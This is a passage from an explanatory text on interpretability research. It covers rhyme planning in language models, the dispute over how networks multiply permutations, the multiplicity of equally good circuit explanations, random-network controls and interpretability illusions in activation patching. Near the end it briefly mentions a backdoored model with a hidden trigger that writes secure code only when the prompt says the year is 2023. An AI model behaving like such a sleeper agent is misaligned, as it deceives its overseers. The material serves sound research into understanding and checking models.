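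The experiment is good evidence against pure improvisation in the carrot poem, but weaker evidence about how often Haiku plans. The 70% figure measures how often Haiku followed a plan that the researchers had inserted. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the readable network may have lacked the right features.

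Lindsey and colleagues also acknowledge that the readable network copies Haiku imperfectly, and that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They present their case studies as proof that a mechanism exists in certain contexts, and say their choice of cases was biased towards what their tools could reveal.

### Looking for the same plan in open models

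Haiku's weights are not public, so researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiment on the same model. In 2026 several groups tried related tests on models that anyone can download.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) used ordinary activation patching, which needs no readable copy of the network. In one pair of prompts, the first line ends with "fright" in the base prompt and "fear" in the source prompt. They patched activations from the source into the base and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". They tested 14 models from three families, with up to 70 billion weights.

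Only one model, Gemma-3-27B, clearly used the line break. Patching a single layer at the line break switched the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. Patching the last word of the first line worked in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as patching the line break began to work. Ma and Rui traced the transfer to five attention heads that carry information from the last word to the line break. Patching only the path through those heads switched the rhyme 57% of the time, while patching through randomly chosen heads had no effect. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the percentages are rough, but the contrast with the other models is large.

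In the other 13 models, patching the line break had almost no effect. Yet in the largest model of every family, a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break. As with Huang and Chang's shape-counting network, the information was present but the model did not use it.

This does not show that those 13 models improvise, because they might choose an ending early and store it somewhere else, such as at the last word of the first line. Patching that word changed the rhyme in most of them, but it would also change the rhyme in a model that improvises, since the rhyme depends on that word either way.

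Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Haiku experiment more directly in four small models of at most 2.6 billion weights. Inserting a word at the line break had a strong effect that differed from the one in Haiku. In one Gemma model, the inserted word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 lines, and the rhyme stayed the same. In a typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", the inserted word was "around", and "out" still fitted the original rhyme.

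The choice of features may explain this result. Jacopin could not find features the way Lindsey and colleagues had, and instead chose ones that directly promote a particular word. These might make the model output the word immediately without resembling a plan to output it later. So Jacopin also ran a test without features. Jacopin took two poems identical up to the last word of the third line and copied the model's whole state at the line break, in every layer, from one to the other. The fourth line switched to the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 of 1,260 without the patch, a difference that chance could easily explain.

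The test could have detected switches in as few as about 1.4% of lines, so it rules out a rate near the 70% seen in Haiku, at least for this model. Jacopin calls the finding a boundary condition rather than a refutation, which seems right because Haiku is a much larger model.

More recent Claude models may plan as Haiku did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method for translating activations into ordinary sentences. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the translations for a simple couplet describe Claude Opus 4.6 as planning in advance to end it on "rabbit". Like a successful probe, these translations do not show that the model uses the plan.

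### Writing towards the rhyme

A model could choose a rhyme word early without choosing the words before it to lead up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, therefore call something planning only if it includes both forward and backward planning. In forward planning, an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to that word or idea.

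Maar, Paperno and colleagues (*What's the plan?*, 2026) found both in 23 open models, the smallest with a billion weights. They took the average difference in activations between lines with two different rhymes and added it to the model's activations at the end of the first line. Without this change, Gemma2 9B followed a line ending in "brick" by writing that a house stood for years, enduring "every trick". When they steered it towards rhymes with "pain", it favoured "sun and rain" instead.

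Researchers tested whether the earlier words in the second line of a rhyming couplet led up to the rhyme. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. It chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, even though the word it was supposed to rhyme with was no longer in its input. The remaining words of the second line must therefore have pointed towards the rhyme.

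Hanna and Ameisen found weaker evidence of planning in Qwen3 models of up to 14 billion weights. Changing the features for rhyming sounds switched the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models. But when they removed the last word and kept steering the model towards the new rhyme, the model was no more likely to produce that rhyme after the line written for it than after the original line. They concluded that these models do little backward planning in couplets. The models come close to improvising, retrieving the rhyming sound from the end of the first line when they are near the end of the second.

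The two tests differed in that Maar and colleagues deleted the first line, while Hanna and Ameisen kept it and continued to steer, which could have hidden a modest effect of the wording. Both groups also found signs of planning over short distances. In Gemma2 9B, the attention heads that carry the rhyme usually affect the choice of words only towards the end of the line. In a few couplets from the largest Qwen3 model that Hanna and Ameisen examined, a feature for a specific word, such as "night", was active before the model wrote "in the night". Planning and improvisation may therefore be less like rival mechanisms than two ends of a scale of how many words ahead the model selects a word.

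The evidence for backward planning is stronger when the planned word comes right after the word it influences. Hanna and Ameisen gave models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to represent the word that will follow. The model with 14 billion weights usually chose correctly, and features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them where a model had failed made it more likely.

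A simpler explanation is that the "accountant" feature directly raises the score of "an" because the two words often occur together. When Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so that only this direct effect remained, the intervention became much weaker. Most of the influence must therefore pass through intermediate steps. Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as a single long word and so does not need to plan. But they found the same kind of planning in sentences about how many dogs are left, where the model has to choose "is" or "are" before it gives the number, and "is 1" is much less likely to be treated as a single word.

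## When do interventions leave the rivals standing?

The tests of retrieval and rhyme were informative because the rival mechanisms predicted different results. Interventions were much less informative in a dispute over some very small networks. Two groups trained the same kind of network on the same task and disagreed about how it worked, even though they could read all its weights and try every possible input. The second group supported its account with a series of interventions. A third group then got the same pattern of results from networks that could not work the way that account described.

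### Combining shuffles

The networks learned to multiply permutations, which are ways of rearranging a set of things. For example, there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 permutations of five cards in slots 1 to 5, counting the one that leaves every card in place. Multiplying two permutations means doing one and then the other. This always has the same effect as some single permutation, which the network has to output. The order matters. If you swap the cards in slots 1 and 2, then those in slots 2 and 3, the card that started in slot 1 ends up in slot 3. If you do the swaps in the opposite order, it ends up in slot 2.

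The 120 shuffles form a group. Roughly, a group is a set with a rule for combining any two members to get a member of the set. One member must change nothing, and each member must have one that undoes it, which can be itself. The hours on a clock also form a group, with addition as the rule.

A subgroup is a smaller group inside a larger one. On a clock, the hours 3, 6, 9 and 12 are a subgroup, because adding any two of them gives one of the four. Adding one hour to each gives 4, 7, 10 and 1, and adding two gives 5, 8, 11 and 2. Mathematicians call the subgroup and its shifted copies cosets. Every hour belongs to exactly one of these three cosets.

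Shuffles have cosets too. The 24 shuffles that leave the card in slot 1 in place form a subgroup. If you follow each of them with a swap of slots 1 and 5, you get the 24 shuffles that move the card in slot 1 to slot 5. These form one of five cosets, one for each slot where the card can end up. If you do the swap first instead, you get the 24 shuffles that bring the card in slot 5 to slot 1. So the same subgroup also divides the shuffles by which card ends up in slot 1.

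### Matrices or cosets?

Each network takes two shuffles and looks up an embedding, or list of numbers, for each. Every unit in the next layer adds a number that depends on the first shuffle to one that depends on the second, then replaces a negative sum with zero (ReLU). The last layer scores the 120 possible answers.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that these networks multiply matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each shuffle of five cards can be written as a 5 × 5 matrix with a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying two of these matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. On this account, the network looks up a matrix for each input and multiplies the two in its hidden layer. To check each candidate answer, it multiplies the product by the matrix that undoes the candidate, then adds up the numbers on the diagonal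 of the result. This sum, called the trace, is largest for the right answer.

In their main network, they found a more compact 4 × 4 version of these matrices, along with a number for each shuffle, 1 or −1, that depends on whether the shuffle takes an even or an odd number of swaps. The traces that their account predicts explained 84.8% of the variation in the network's scores. They could recover the product matrices from the hidden units almost exactly. When they removed the product's pattern from the hidden layer, the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) rose from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.8 that guessing evenly among the 120 answers would give. Removing the patterns of the two separate inputs made no difference.

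Stander, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, trained networks of the same design and found that nearly every hidden unit received the same number for all the shuffles in a coset. They concluded that the units track cosets. Apart from the 1s and −1s, they found no evidence that the network multiplies matrices.

One unit might deal with whether the combined shuffle moves the card in slot 1 to slot 5. The first shuffle moves that card to some slot. The second shuffle takes a card from some slot and puts it in slot 5. The card gets from slot 1 to slot 5 only if these two slots are the same. The unit therefore receives numbers like these:

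| Slot | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If the first shuffle moves the card to this slot | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| If the second shuffle fills slot 5 from this slot | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |

The two numbers cancel only when the slots match. If the sum is positive, the unit fires, so the card cannot end up in slot 5. If the unit does not fire, the sum could be either zero or negative, so the network needs another unit with all the signs reversed to detect negative sums. Together, the 25 combinations of starting slot and final slot identify the combined shuffle.

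Stander and colleagues checked that the units that follow the cosets of a subgroup account for the networks' accuracy. They trained 128 networks on five-card shuffles and removed the few units that did not follow the cosets of any subgroup. Accuracy stayed the same in 126 networks and fell to 98% or 99% in the other two.

Much of the evidence for matrices fits cosets equally well. The trace of a 5 × 5 shuffle matrix is the number of cards that the shuffle leaves in place. When the network compares the combined shuffle with a candidate, the trace is the number of cards that both send to the same slot. This is also the number of cosets, of the kind in the table, that the two shuffles share. (With the 4 × 4 matrices, the trace is one less.) A network that multiplied matrices and one that counted shared cosets could therefore give the candidates much the same scores.

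### The same tests without cosets

Stander and colleagues therefore intervened on the network. The two inputs need different sets of cosets, so swapping their embeddings should ruin the network's performance. Flipping the sign of one embedding should also ruin it, because the numbers would no longer cancel, but flipping both signs should make no difference. On this account, the network relies on how far the sum is from zero, so replacing ReLU with the absolute value, which turns −3 into 3 instead of 0, should improve performance. They also added noise to the sums to test whether zero was special. All the results matched their expectations.

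Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, repeated the tests on networks that add numbers modulo 53. The size of a subgroup always divides the size of the group, and 53 is prime, so the only subgroups are zero by itself and the whole group. Using zero as the subgroup puts each number in a separate coset, and using the whole group puts all the numbers in one coset. Neither helps with addition, so these networks cannot be using the coset mechanism.

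| Change to the network | Accuracy: shuffles | Accuracy: modulo 53 | Loss: shuffles | Loss: modulo 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.99% | 99.55% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.071 |
| Swap the embeddings | 1% | 3.85% | 4.76 | 4.15 |
| Flip one sign | 0% | 0% | 22.4 | 17.2 |
| Flip both signs | 100% | 99.69% | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.066 |
| Absolute value for ReLU | 100% | 99.88% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0045 |
| Noise averaging +1 | 88% | 49.80% | 0.029 | 1.79 |
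| Noise averaging −1 | 98% | 83.17% | 0.0021 | 0.78 |

The modulo 53 networks started out worse because Wu and colleagues trained them for less time, but every change had the same kind of effect.

At least the first few rows are easy to explain. A network of this design learns a separate code for each input, so swapping the embeddings disrupts it even though 3 + 5 and 5 + 3 are equal. Flipping one sign breaks any mechanism that relies on adding the two numbers.

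The effect of the absolute value looks more specific, and Stander and colleagues considered it a strange property that the matrix account did not predict. Wu and colleagues explain it by splitting ReLU into two parts. For any sum *s*,

ReLU(*s*) = *s*/2 + |*s*|/2

When the last layer adds up all the units' contributions, the *s*/2 parts cancel and only the |*s*|/2 parts affect the scores. Replacing ReLU with |*s*| therefore roughly doubles the scores, including the right answer's lead over the others. With one serious competitor, the loss is about e^(−lead), so a lead of 13 gives a loss of about 2 millionths and a lead of 26 gives about 5 trillionths. The loss will fall like this in any network that is nearly always right if the *s*/2 parts cancel, whether or not the network uses cosets. Flipping both signs is harmless for the same reason, since |−*s*| equals |*s*|.

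The results were about as likely without cosets as with them, so the likelihood ratio is near 1. Chughtai and colleagues regard modular addition as another case of matrix multiplication, with matrices that rotate a circle. If they are right, Wu's control networks multiply matrices and still pass the coset tests. Wu and colleagues' formula for these networks is closer to the pizza algorithm than to the clock algorithm, but that mechanism doesn't use cosets either.

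The interventions could still have counted heavily against the coset account, if the networks had kept working after Stander and colleagues flipped one sign. But passing this test was weak evidence for the account. The weights provided better evidence. The matrix account gives no reason to expect a unit's input to be constant within a coset. Nor does it explain why units that track the same coset have similar outgoing weights (an average correlation of 81.4%) while units that track different cosets of the same type do not (−0.2%).

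### What both groups had missed

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices and the cosets were parts of one mechanism. With four cards, each slot can be represented by a corner of a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four identical triangular faces. For every shuffle of the cards, some turn or reflection of the tetrahedron moves its corners in the same way, and a 3 × 3 matrix describes that movement. With five cards, the shape has five corners and exists in four dimensions, so the matrices are 4 × 4. Wu and colleagues extracted shapes like these directly from the weights of trained networks.

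The shape explains where the numbers in a unit come from. The coset account requires them to cancel when the slots match but doesn't specify their values, and a poor choice could leave the sum close to zero when the slots do not match. According to Wu and colleagues, the numbers are the heights of the shape's corners, measured along a direction shared by all 25 units that belong to the shape. A unit fires only when the combined shuffle does not make a particular move, and its outgoing weights lower the scores of candidates that do make it. Once the network adds up all 25 units, the right answer leads by the same margin for all 14,400 pairs of inputs.

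This account also explains a puzzling earlier result. Chughtai and colleagues had found that networks learn one of the two kinds of 4 × 4 matrices for five-card shuffles much more often than the other, although both are the same size. Wu and colleagues point out that the kind learned more often rearranges a set of five points, so it needs 5 × 5 = 25 units. The other kind needs a set of at least ten points and therefore 100 units, nearly all of the 128 in the main network that Chughtai and colleagues studied.

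Both earlier groups had correctly described the individual units, but neither had fully explained how the units combine to produce the answer. A more discriminating intervention could have tested this by rearranging the five numbers in each unit, using a different order for each unit but the same order for both inputs, so that they still cancel whenever the slots match. This should do little harm if cancellation is all that matters. If the shared direction matters, the right answer's lead should start to vary from one input to the next.

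### Turning an explanation into a proof

Wu and colleagues tested their account in a different way. They reasoned that someone who knows how a network works should be able to prove that it gives the right answers, with less effort than trying every input. They wrote a program that takes a network and an explanation of it and works out a guaranteed minimum accuracy:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
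2. It calculates how far the right answer leads in the idealised network. If the explanation makes the lead the same for every input, checking one is enough.
3. For each pair of inputs, it calculates a limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from the idealised ones.
4. It counts the pairs for which this difference is too small to overturn the lead.

Suppose the right answer leads by 10 in the idealised network. If the real network can raise a wrong answer by at most 4 and lower the right one by at most 3, the right answer still leads by at least 3.

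The guarantee can never exceed the network's true accuracy, whatever explanation the program receives. A badly wrong explanation makes the idealised network too different from the real one, and the guarantee falls towards zero. Interchange intervention accuracy, by contrast, can be high even for a wrong hypothesis, as it was with "(*p* and *q*) or *r*".

Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles. Their explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of them, and the proof took about a third as long as trying every input. For roughly half of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was zero. They found that many of these networks did not fit the explanation. In some, the direction varied between units, and in others some of the 25 combinations were missing. The networks with a varying direction also tended to have a higher loss, as expected if sharing a direction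 is useful. The interventions did not reveal these mismatches, and every network had the coset pattern.

The same kind of proof based on cosets alone guaranteed 0% for every network. For the proof, Wu and colleagues had to assume the worst about everything the coset account left open, and they accept that some of their assumptions may have been stricter than necessary. A failed proof is therefore only weak evidence against an explanation such as the coset account.

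A successful proof guarantees that the network is accurate and shows that the explanation captures enough about the weights to prove it, but a different explanation might do so equally well. The proof also requires an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which exists for group multiplication but not for continuing a story.

### When every test gives a perfect score

The coset tests were a poor choice, and someone could design better ones. Knowing what to do is harder when several explanations get perfect scores on the tests researchers normally accept. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such cases in networks small enough that they could list the possible explanations.

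They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network could do this in several ways. For example, it could check that at least one input is 1 but not both, or it could check separately for the two cases where XOR is 1, which are the first input being 1 and the second 0, and the reverse.

They first looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR perfectly with everything else removed, and found 85. They then tried to label each unit in these parts with a logical operation, such as AND or OR, that was consistent with its activations. Each part had 535.8 valid labelings on average, for a total of about 45,500.

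They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two procedures for computing XOR and using interchange interventions to test places in the network that might hold the intermediate results. They found 159 arrangements with 100% accuracy, including some for each procedure, so neither the procedure nor its location was unique.

The problem was worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two units each to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect arrangement, and none had exactly one set of labels. Training a network on more logical operations at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, perhaps because it left less spare capacity. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone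 contained 3,209 parts that worked perfectly by themselves.

### How different are the explanations?

These counts exaggerate the disagreement. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 sets of labels for one part of another XOR network, and some are nearly the same. Two sets differ only in the last unit, which receives one signal that is 1 when the inputs are equal and a second that is 1 unless both inputs are 1. The unit computes "not the first signal" under one set of labels and "the second signal but not the first" under the other. These could give different outputs only if both signals were 0, which is impossible because the inputs would have to be different from each other and also both be 1.

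A researcher could force the unit into this impossible state by taking its two signals from different runs. The output should be 1 under one set of labels and 0 under the other, so the intervention would distinguish the two sets. But the network never enters this state when it computes XOR, and it's debatable whether its behaviour there is part of how it computes XOR.

Other disagreements arise because the search allows only yes-or-no labels. Some sets label a unit in the first layer "not both", and others label the same unit "neither". The thresholds show that its activation is highest when neither input is 1, lower when one is, and lowest when both are. Which label fits depends on where one draws the line between 0 and 1. It would be simpler to say that the unit's activation falls as the number of 1s rises, but the search could not return that description.

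This doesn't remove all of the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 formulas for XOR on the same network, and four had arrangements that passed every interchange intervention. Preferring the simplest explanation would shorten the list, but they doubt it would leave only one. They also ask why anyone should reject an entirely different explanation just because it uses one more unit.

### Dead salmon and random networks

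In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time tested many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for those that would pass by chance, and it found some that seemed to respond.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has a similar problem, because many of its methods find explanations even in networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. This happens more easily when a method is very flexible in how it matches an algorithm to a network. In one experiment, probes used the activations of BERT, an early language model, to predict whether a film review was positive. They did much better than chance at every layer. But probes also worked on 100 copies of BERT with random weights, and a statistical test could not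 distinguish the trained model from the copies at any layer. When the task was to identify parts of speech, probes did clearly better on the trained model than on the random copies only at the middle layers. Much of this information is already present in the words and is preserved by random layers.

The first part of the paper's remedy is to run the same analysis on random networks and see how often they do as well as the trained one:

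p = (1 + random networks that score at least as well) / (1 + random networks tried)

If none of 20 random networks matches the trained one, the p-value is 1/21, or just under 5%. Swammerdam could have run a similar control by putting a dead muscle in the syringe and pulling the silver wire, to see how far the drop would sink without a contraction.

A random network is not always the best comparison. It can't combine shuffles, so it would have failed the coset tests, and that failure would have made the coset account look good. Wu and colleagues learned more from a network that did the task well by other means. The paper also recommends other controls, such as partly trained networks, and notes that different controls are suited to different questions.

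### Two routes to the same answer

Comparisons with random networks do not help choose between two explanations that both fit the trained network well. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a system in which two components, A and B, back each other up. The input *X* is 0 or 1, A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either A or B is 1.

Suppose researchers judge an explanation by removing everything it leaves out and checking that the output is still right. "Only A matters" passes, because A can do the job without B. "Only B matters" passes too, and so does "both matter". No amount of data from this test will separate them. To do that, researchers have to force one component to 1 while the input is 0:

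| | *X* = 0 | *X* = 1 | *X* = 0, A forced to 1 | *X* = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The actual system | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Only A matters" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "Only B matters" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "Both matter" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only "both matter" fits every column. If we had preferred the simplest explanation, we would have rejected the right one and been left with a tie between the two wrong ones.

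Richer tests can only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly. It was obvious which test to add in this system, but in a large network, a backup route may operate only on some inputs, and nobody knows in advance which interventions will reveal it. Interchange interventions distinguish the explanations in this table, but they failed to rule out several in the XOR networks.

The second part of the remedy is therefore about reporting. Researchers should state which inputs and interventions an explanation has to account for, which kinds of explanation they considered, how they measured error, and how uncertain their results are. If several explanations fit equally well, they should report all of them, not just the one their method happened to find. Such reporting would have made clear that the interventions in the dispute over shuffles had not excluded other mechanisms, though it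 would not have settled the dispute.

In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) try to avoid the problem by asking the easier question of whether two networks work the same way, whatever that way is. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect the task. The pair scores 1 if a network's activations are no more similar to those of its own variants than to those of the other network, and 0 if they are always more similar to those of its own variants.

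They tested this on networks they had built to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some of the networks sorted the list and others counted its numbers. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting procedures and 0.01 between sorting and counting. The method also separated two families of language models that earlier studies had found to complete sentences like the one about John and Mary in different ways. It could let researchers study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. But researchers first need to identify the circuit that does the task to know which parts of a language model are safe to alter, and Méloux and colleagues have shown that there may be many candidate circuits.

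### Is it enough to predict and control?

One can reply that this doesn't matter much, because an explanation that predicts what a network will do and helps people control it has served its purpose, even if another explanation would have served it too. Méloux and colleagues present this as a reasonable position, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* discusses it sympathetically.

The system with two routes is a good test of this reply. Someone who believes that only A matters will predict the output correctly for every input. But if they remove A to switch the output off, the output will stay the same, because B still supplies the answer. To learn in advance that their explanation was useless for controlling the output, they would have needed the same interventions as someone who wanted to know the true mechanism.

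Prediction can also fail when the inputs change. "This model writes secure code" correctly predicts the behavior of the model with the hidden trigger only as long as every prompt gives the year as 2023. A probe on a random network may be useful for sorting film reviews, but it is not evidence of what the network has learned.

The reply works better for the two sets of XOR labels that differ only in an impossible state. Both sets give the same predictions for every input, and their predictions about interventions differ only if someone forces the network into that state. Which set is right makes no practical difference to anyone who does not plan to do that.

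The reply is sound when the rivals predict the same result for every input and intervention that anybody cares about. When their predictions differ for an input or intervention, researchers should try it. They may also need a new kind of evidence, such as Helmholtz's timing of the nerve signal, or a closer look at the evidence they have. Wu and colleagues, for example, found their shapes by looking for more structure in the same kind of weights that both earlier groups had examined.

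## What changes when information is spread over many units?

The comparison with Swammerdam's muscle experiment fails most seriously when it comes to locating the thing to be changed. Swammerdam could see where the muscle ended and cut it out whole, and he knew what to measure. A researcher who thinks that a network stores *a* + *b* has no visible boundary to cut along, so they have to find the sum before changing it, and every later result depends on their having found the right thing.

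### Two facts in two units

In a distributed representation, a pattern over many units carries the information, and each unit may help to carry other information too. Suppose that a layer has just two units and has to store two facts about a prompt. One is the city, which is 1 for Paris and −1 for Rome. The other is the language, which is 1 for English and −1 for Italian. The first unit's activation is the city plus the language, and the second unit's is the city minus the language:

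| Prompt | City | Language | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eiffel Tower, in English | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Colosseum, in English | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| Eiffel Tower, in Italian | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 |
| Colosseum, in Italian | −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

A researcher who wants to change only the city might patch units from the last prompt into the first, one at a time. Replacing unit 1 changes (2, 0) to (−2, 0), which switches both the city and the language. Replacing unit 2 does nothing, because it is 0 in both prompts. Although the layer stores the city perfectly, neither patch shows where it is stored.

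The network encodes the city along the direction (1, 1). Raising both units by the same amount changes the city but not the language, so the researcher should replace only the part of the activations that lies along this direction. This gives (0, −2), the state for the Colosseum in English. A direction is the simplest case of a subspace, and larger subspaces combine several directions.

### Three facts in two units

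A network can also store more facts than it has units, which is called superposition. Suppose the same two units have to record whether a picture contains a cat, a car or a violin. The network can assign the objects three directions spaced evenly around a circle: (1, 0) for a cat, (−0.5, 0.87) for a car and (−0.5, −0.87) for a violin.

A later unit checks for an object by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers in that object's direction, adding the results and replacing a negative total with zero. If the picture contains only a cat, the total is 1 for the cat and −0.5 for each of the other objects. The negative totals become 0, so the readings are correct. With a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for the cat and the car fall to 0.5 each. With all three objects, the activations cancel to (0, 0), so every reading is 0 and no object is detected.

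Superposition suits facts that rarely occur together. Larger layers have room for many directions that are nearly at right angles to each other, so the facts interfere less.

Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. In the picture example, the first unit responds one way to cats and the opposite way to cars and violins. The units that store the city and the language also have two roles each, even though that layer has no more facts than units. The forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe in neurons, from superposition, which is only one possible explanation for it.

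### Learning which direction to patch

In the example with the city, the right direction was obvious because the example specified it. In a real layer with hundreds of units, researchers usually look for it with a method called distributed alignment search, which Geiger's group introduced in 2023. It works as follows:

1. The researcher chooses a layer, a variable in a hypothesised algorithm, such as *a* + *b*, and the number of directions to look for.
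2. Starting from an arbitrary direction, a program patches many pairs of inputs along it and records the network's outputs.
3. The program compares these outputs with the ones the algorithm predicts, and adjusts the direction to make the predicted outputs more likely. The network's own weights stay fixed.
4. After many rounds, the researcher tests the final direction on new pairs and reports the interchange intervention accuracy.

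If **v** is a direction of length 1, each patch follows the formula

patched = base + (source · **v** − base · **v**) **v**

where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Everything at right angles to **v** keeps its value from the base run.

The method can find things that patching single components misses. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that studied shuffles, applied it to GPT-2 small in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, using sentences like the one about John and Mary. They looked for a signal that records whether the repeated name came first or second. They found it in the residual stream, the running list of activations for each word, which every layer reads and adds to. When they patched one direction there after layer 8, the model produced the predicted name about 70% of the time.

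Attention heads in that layer produce much of the signal, but no single head seems to carry it. Wu and colleagues scored 0% when they searched within any one head, and less than 20% when they searched within the two most important heads together. An experimenter who tested each head separately would have concluded that the layer played no part in the signal.

Because the search looks for a direction that changes the output in the predicted way, finding one is weaker evidence than seeing the same effect from a direction chosen in advance. Testing on new inputs guards against a direction that works only for the training examples, but a direction that passes can still work for the wrong reason.

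### Patching what nothing reads

Changing the activity along a direction can change the output even if the network does not normally use that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can occur with only two units. The first records a feature as 1 or −1, but no later part of the network reads it. The second is read by later parts, but it is always 0 when the network runs normally. The network computes its answer in another way.

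Now patch from an input with activations (1, 0) into one with (−1, 0), along the direction (1, 1)/√2. The source has 1/√2 along this direction and the base has −1/√2, so the patch has to add √2 times the direction, which is (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second unit is now 1, and the output changes. The first unit, which the network ignores, determined the size of the patch. The patch affected the output through the second unit, which carries no information about the feature. Patching either unit alone would not have changed the output. Neither would patching both completely, because the result would be (1, 0), with the second unit still 0.

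Makelov and colleagues also built a complete network in which the patch exactly reproduces the effect of the real route. The network copies its input *x* into the first and third of its three units and leaves the second at 0. Its output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals *x*. If the base input is 1 and the source is 5, patching the third unit gives the correct output, 5. Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), which also gives 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, so someone who looked only at the outputs could not tell the two patches apart.

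This can easily happen in large networks. In GPT-2 small, each layer of ordinary units (an MLP layer) has 3,072 units but passes on only 768 numbers. At least 2,304 independent directions, three-quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on anything later, though the activations still vary along them from one input to the next.

Makelov and colleagues looked for an example in layer 8, searching its units for the same signal about the order of the names. Earlier work had found that these units contribute little to the task. They measured how much of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A score of 0% means no change, and a score above 100% means that the preference reversed on average. They then split the direction they had found into a part that can affect later layers and a part that cannot, and patched each separately.

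| What the researchers patched | Preference removed | Answers switched |
|---|---|---|
| All the units in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part that later layers can read | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Only the part that they cannot read | 0% | 0% |
| A direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

Intervening on the direction in layer 8 removed almost half of the preference, but replacing the whole layer slightly strengthened the preference. Most of the direction's effect also disappeared without the part that later computations don't use. The direction in the residual stream passed the same test. Without its unused part, intervening on it still removed 127.5% of the preference. Makelov and colleagues regard this second direction as a real success for the method.

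Makelov and colleagues think the same illusion explains a puzzle about editing facts. Kevin Meng's group had shown how to change a fact that a language model recalls, such as which city a landmark is in, by slightly adjusting the weights of one layer. Later work found that such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that patching along one direction is approximately equivalent to such an edit. An edit could therefore succeed by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use, so its success would not show where the fact is stored.

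### Is it an illusion?

Wu and colleagues reject the word because they think these directions reflect real facts about how networks represent information. They explain this using the three-unit network, whose output *x* can also be written as *x* − *x* + *x*. In this form, the direction (1, 1, 0) carries one copy of the input, the direction (1, −1, 0) carries a second copy with the opposite effect, and the third unit carries the last. The first two copies normally cancel. Patching (1, 1, 0) replaces only the first copy, which gives 5 − 1 + 1 = 5.

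Both descriptions are mathematically correct. In one, the first two units do nothing, while in the other they contain two routes that always cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, where rotating the axes turns one description into the other. They doubt that this is true of a real model, because the second description would require almost every MLP layer between two communicating parts of the model to contain a pair of cancelling routes, which they consider implausible.

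Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. They applied it to the third unit of the toy network, which both sides accept as a real route. When they patched only the readable part of that unit's direction, the output rose from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. But the 1.8 depends on treating the readable part as a vector of length less than 1. Replacing everything along the readable part's direction gives an output of 5, so the third unit passes the test.

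However, (1, 1, 0) then passes too. The output of this network depends on a single combination of the units, so every direction that affects it has the same readable part. The test therefore cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones here, whichever way it is calculated. The test is more useful in GPT-2, where, as in the two-unit example, the main route runs outside the layer under test.

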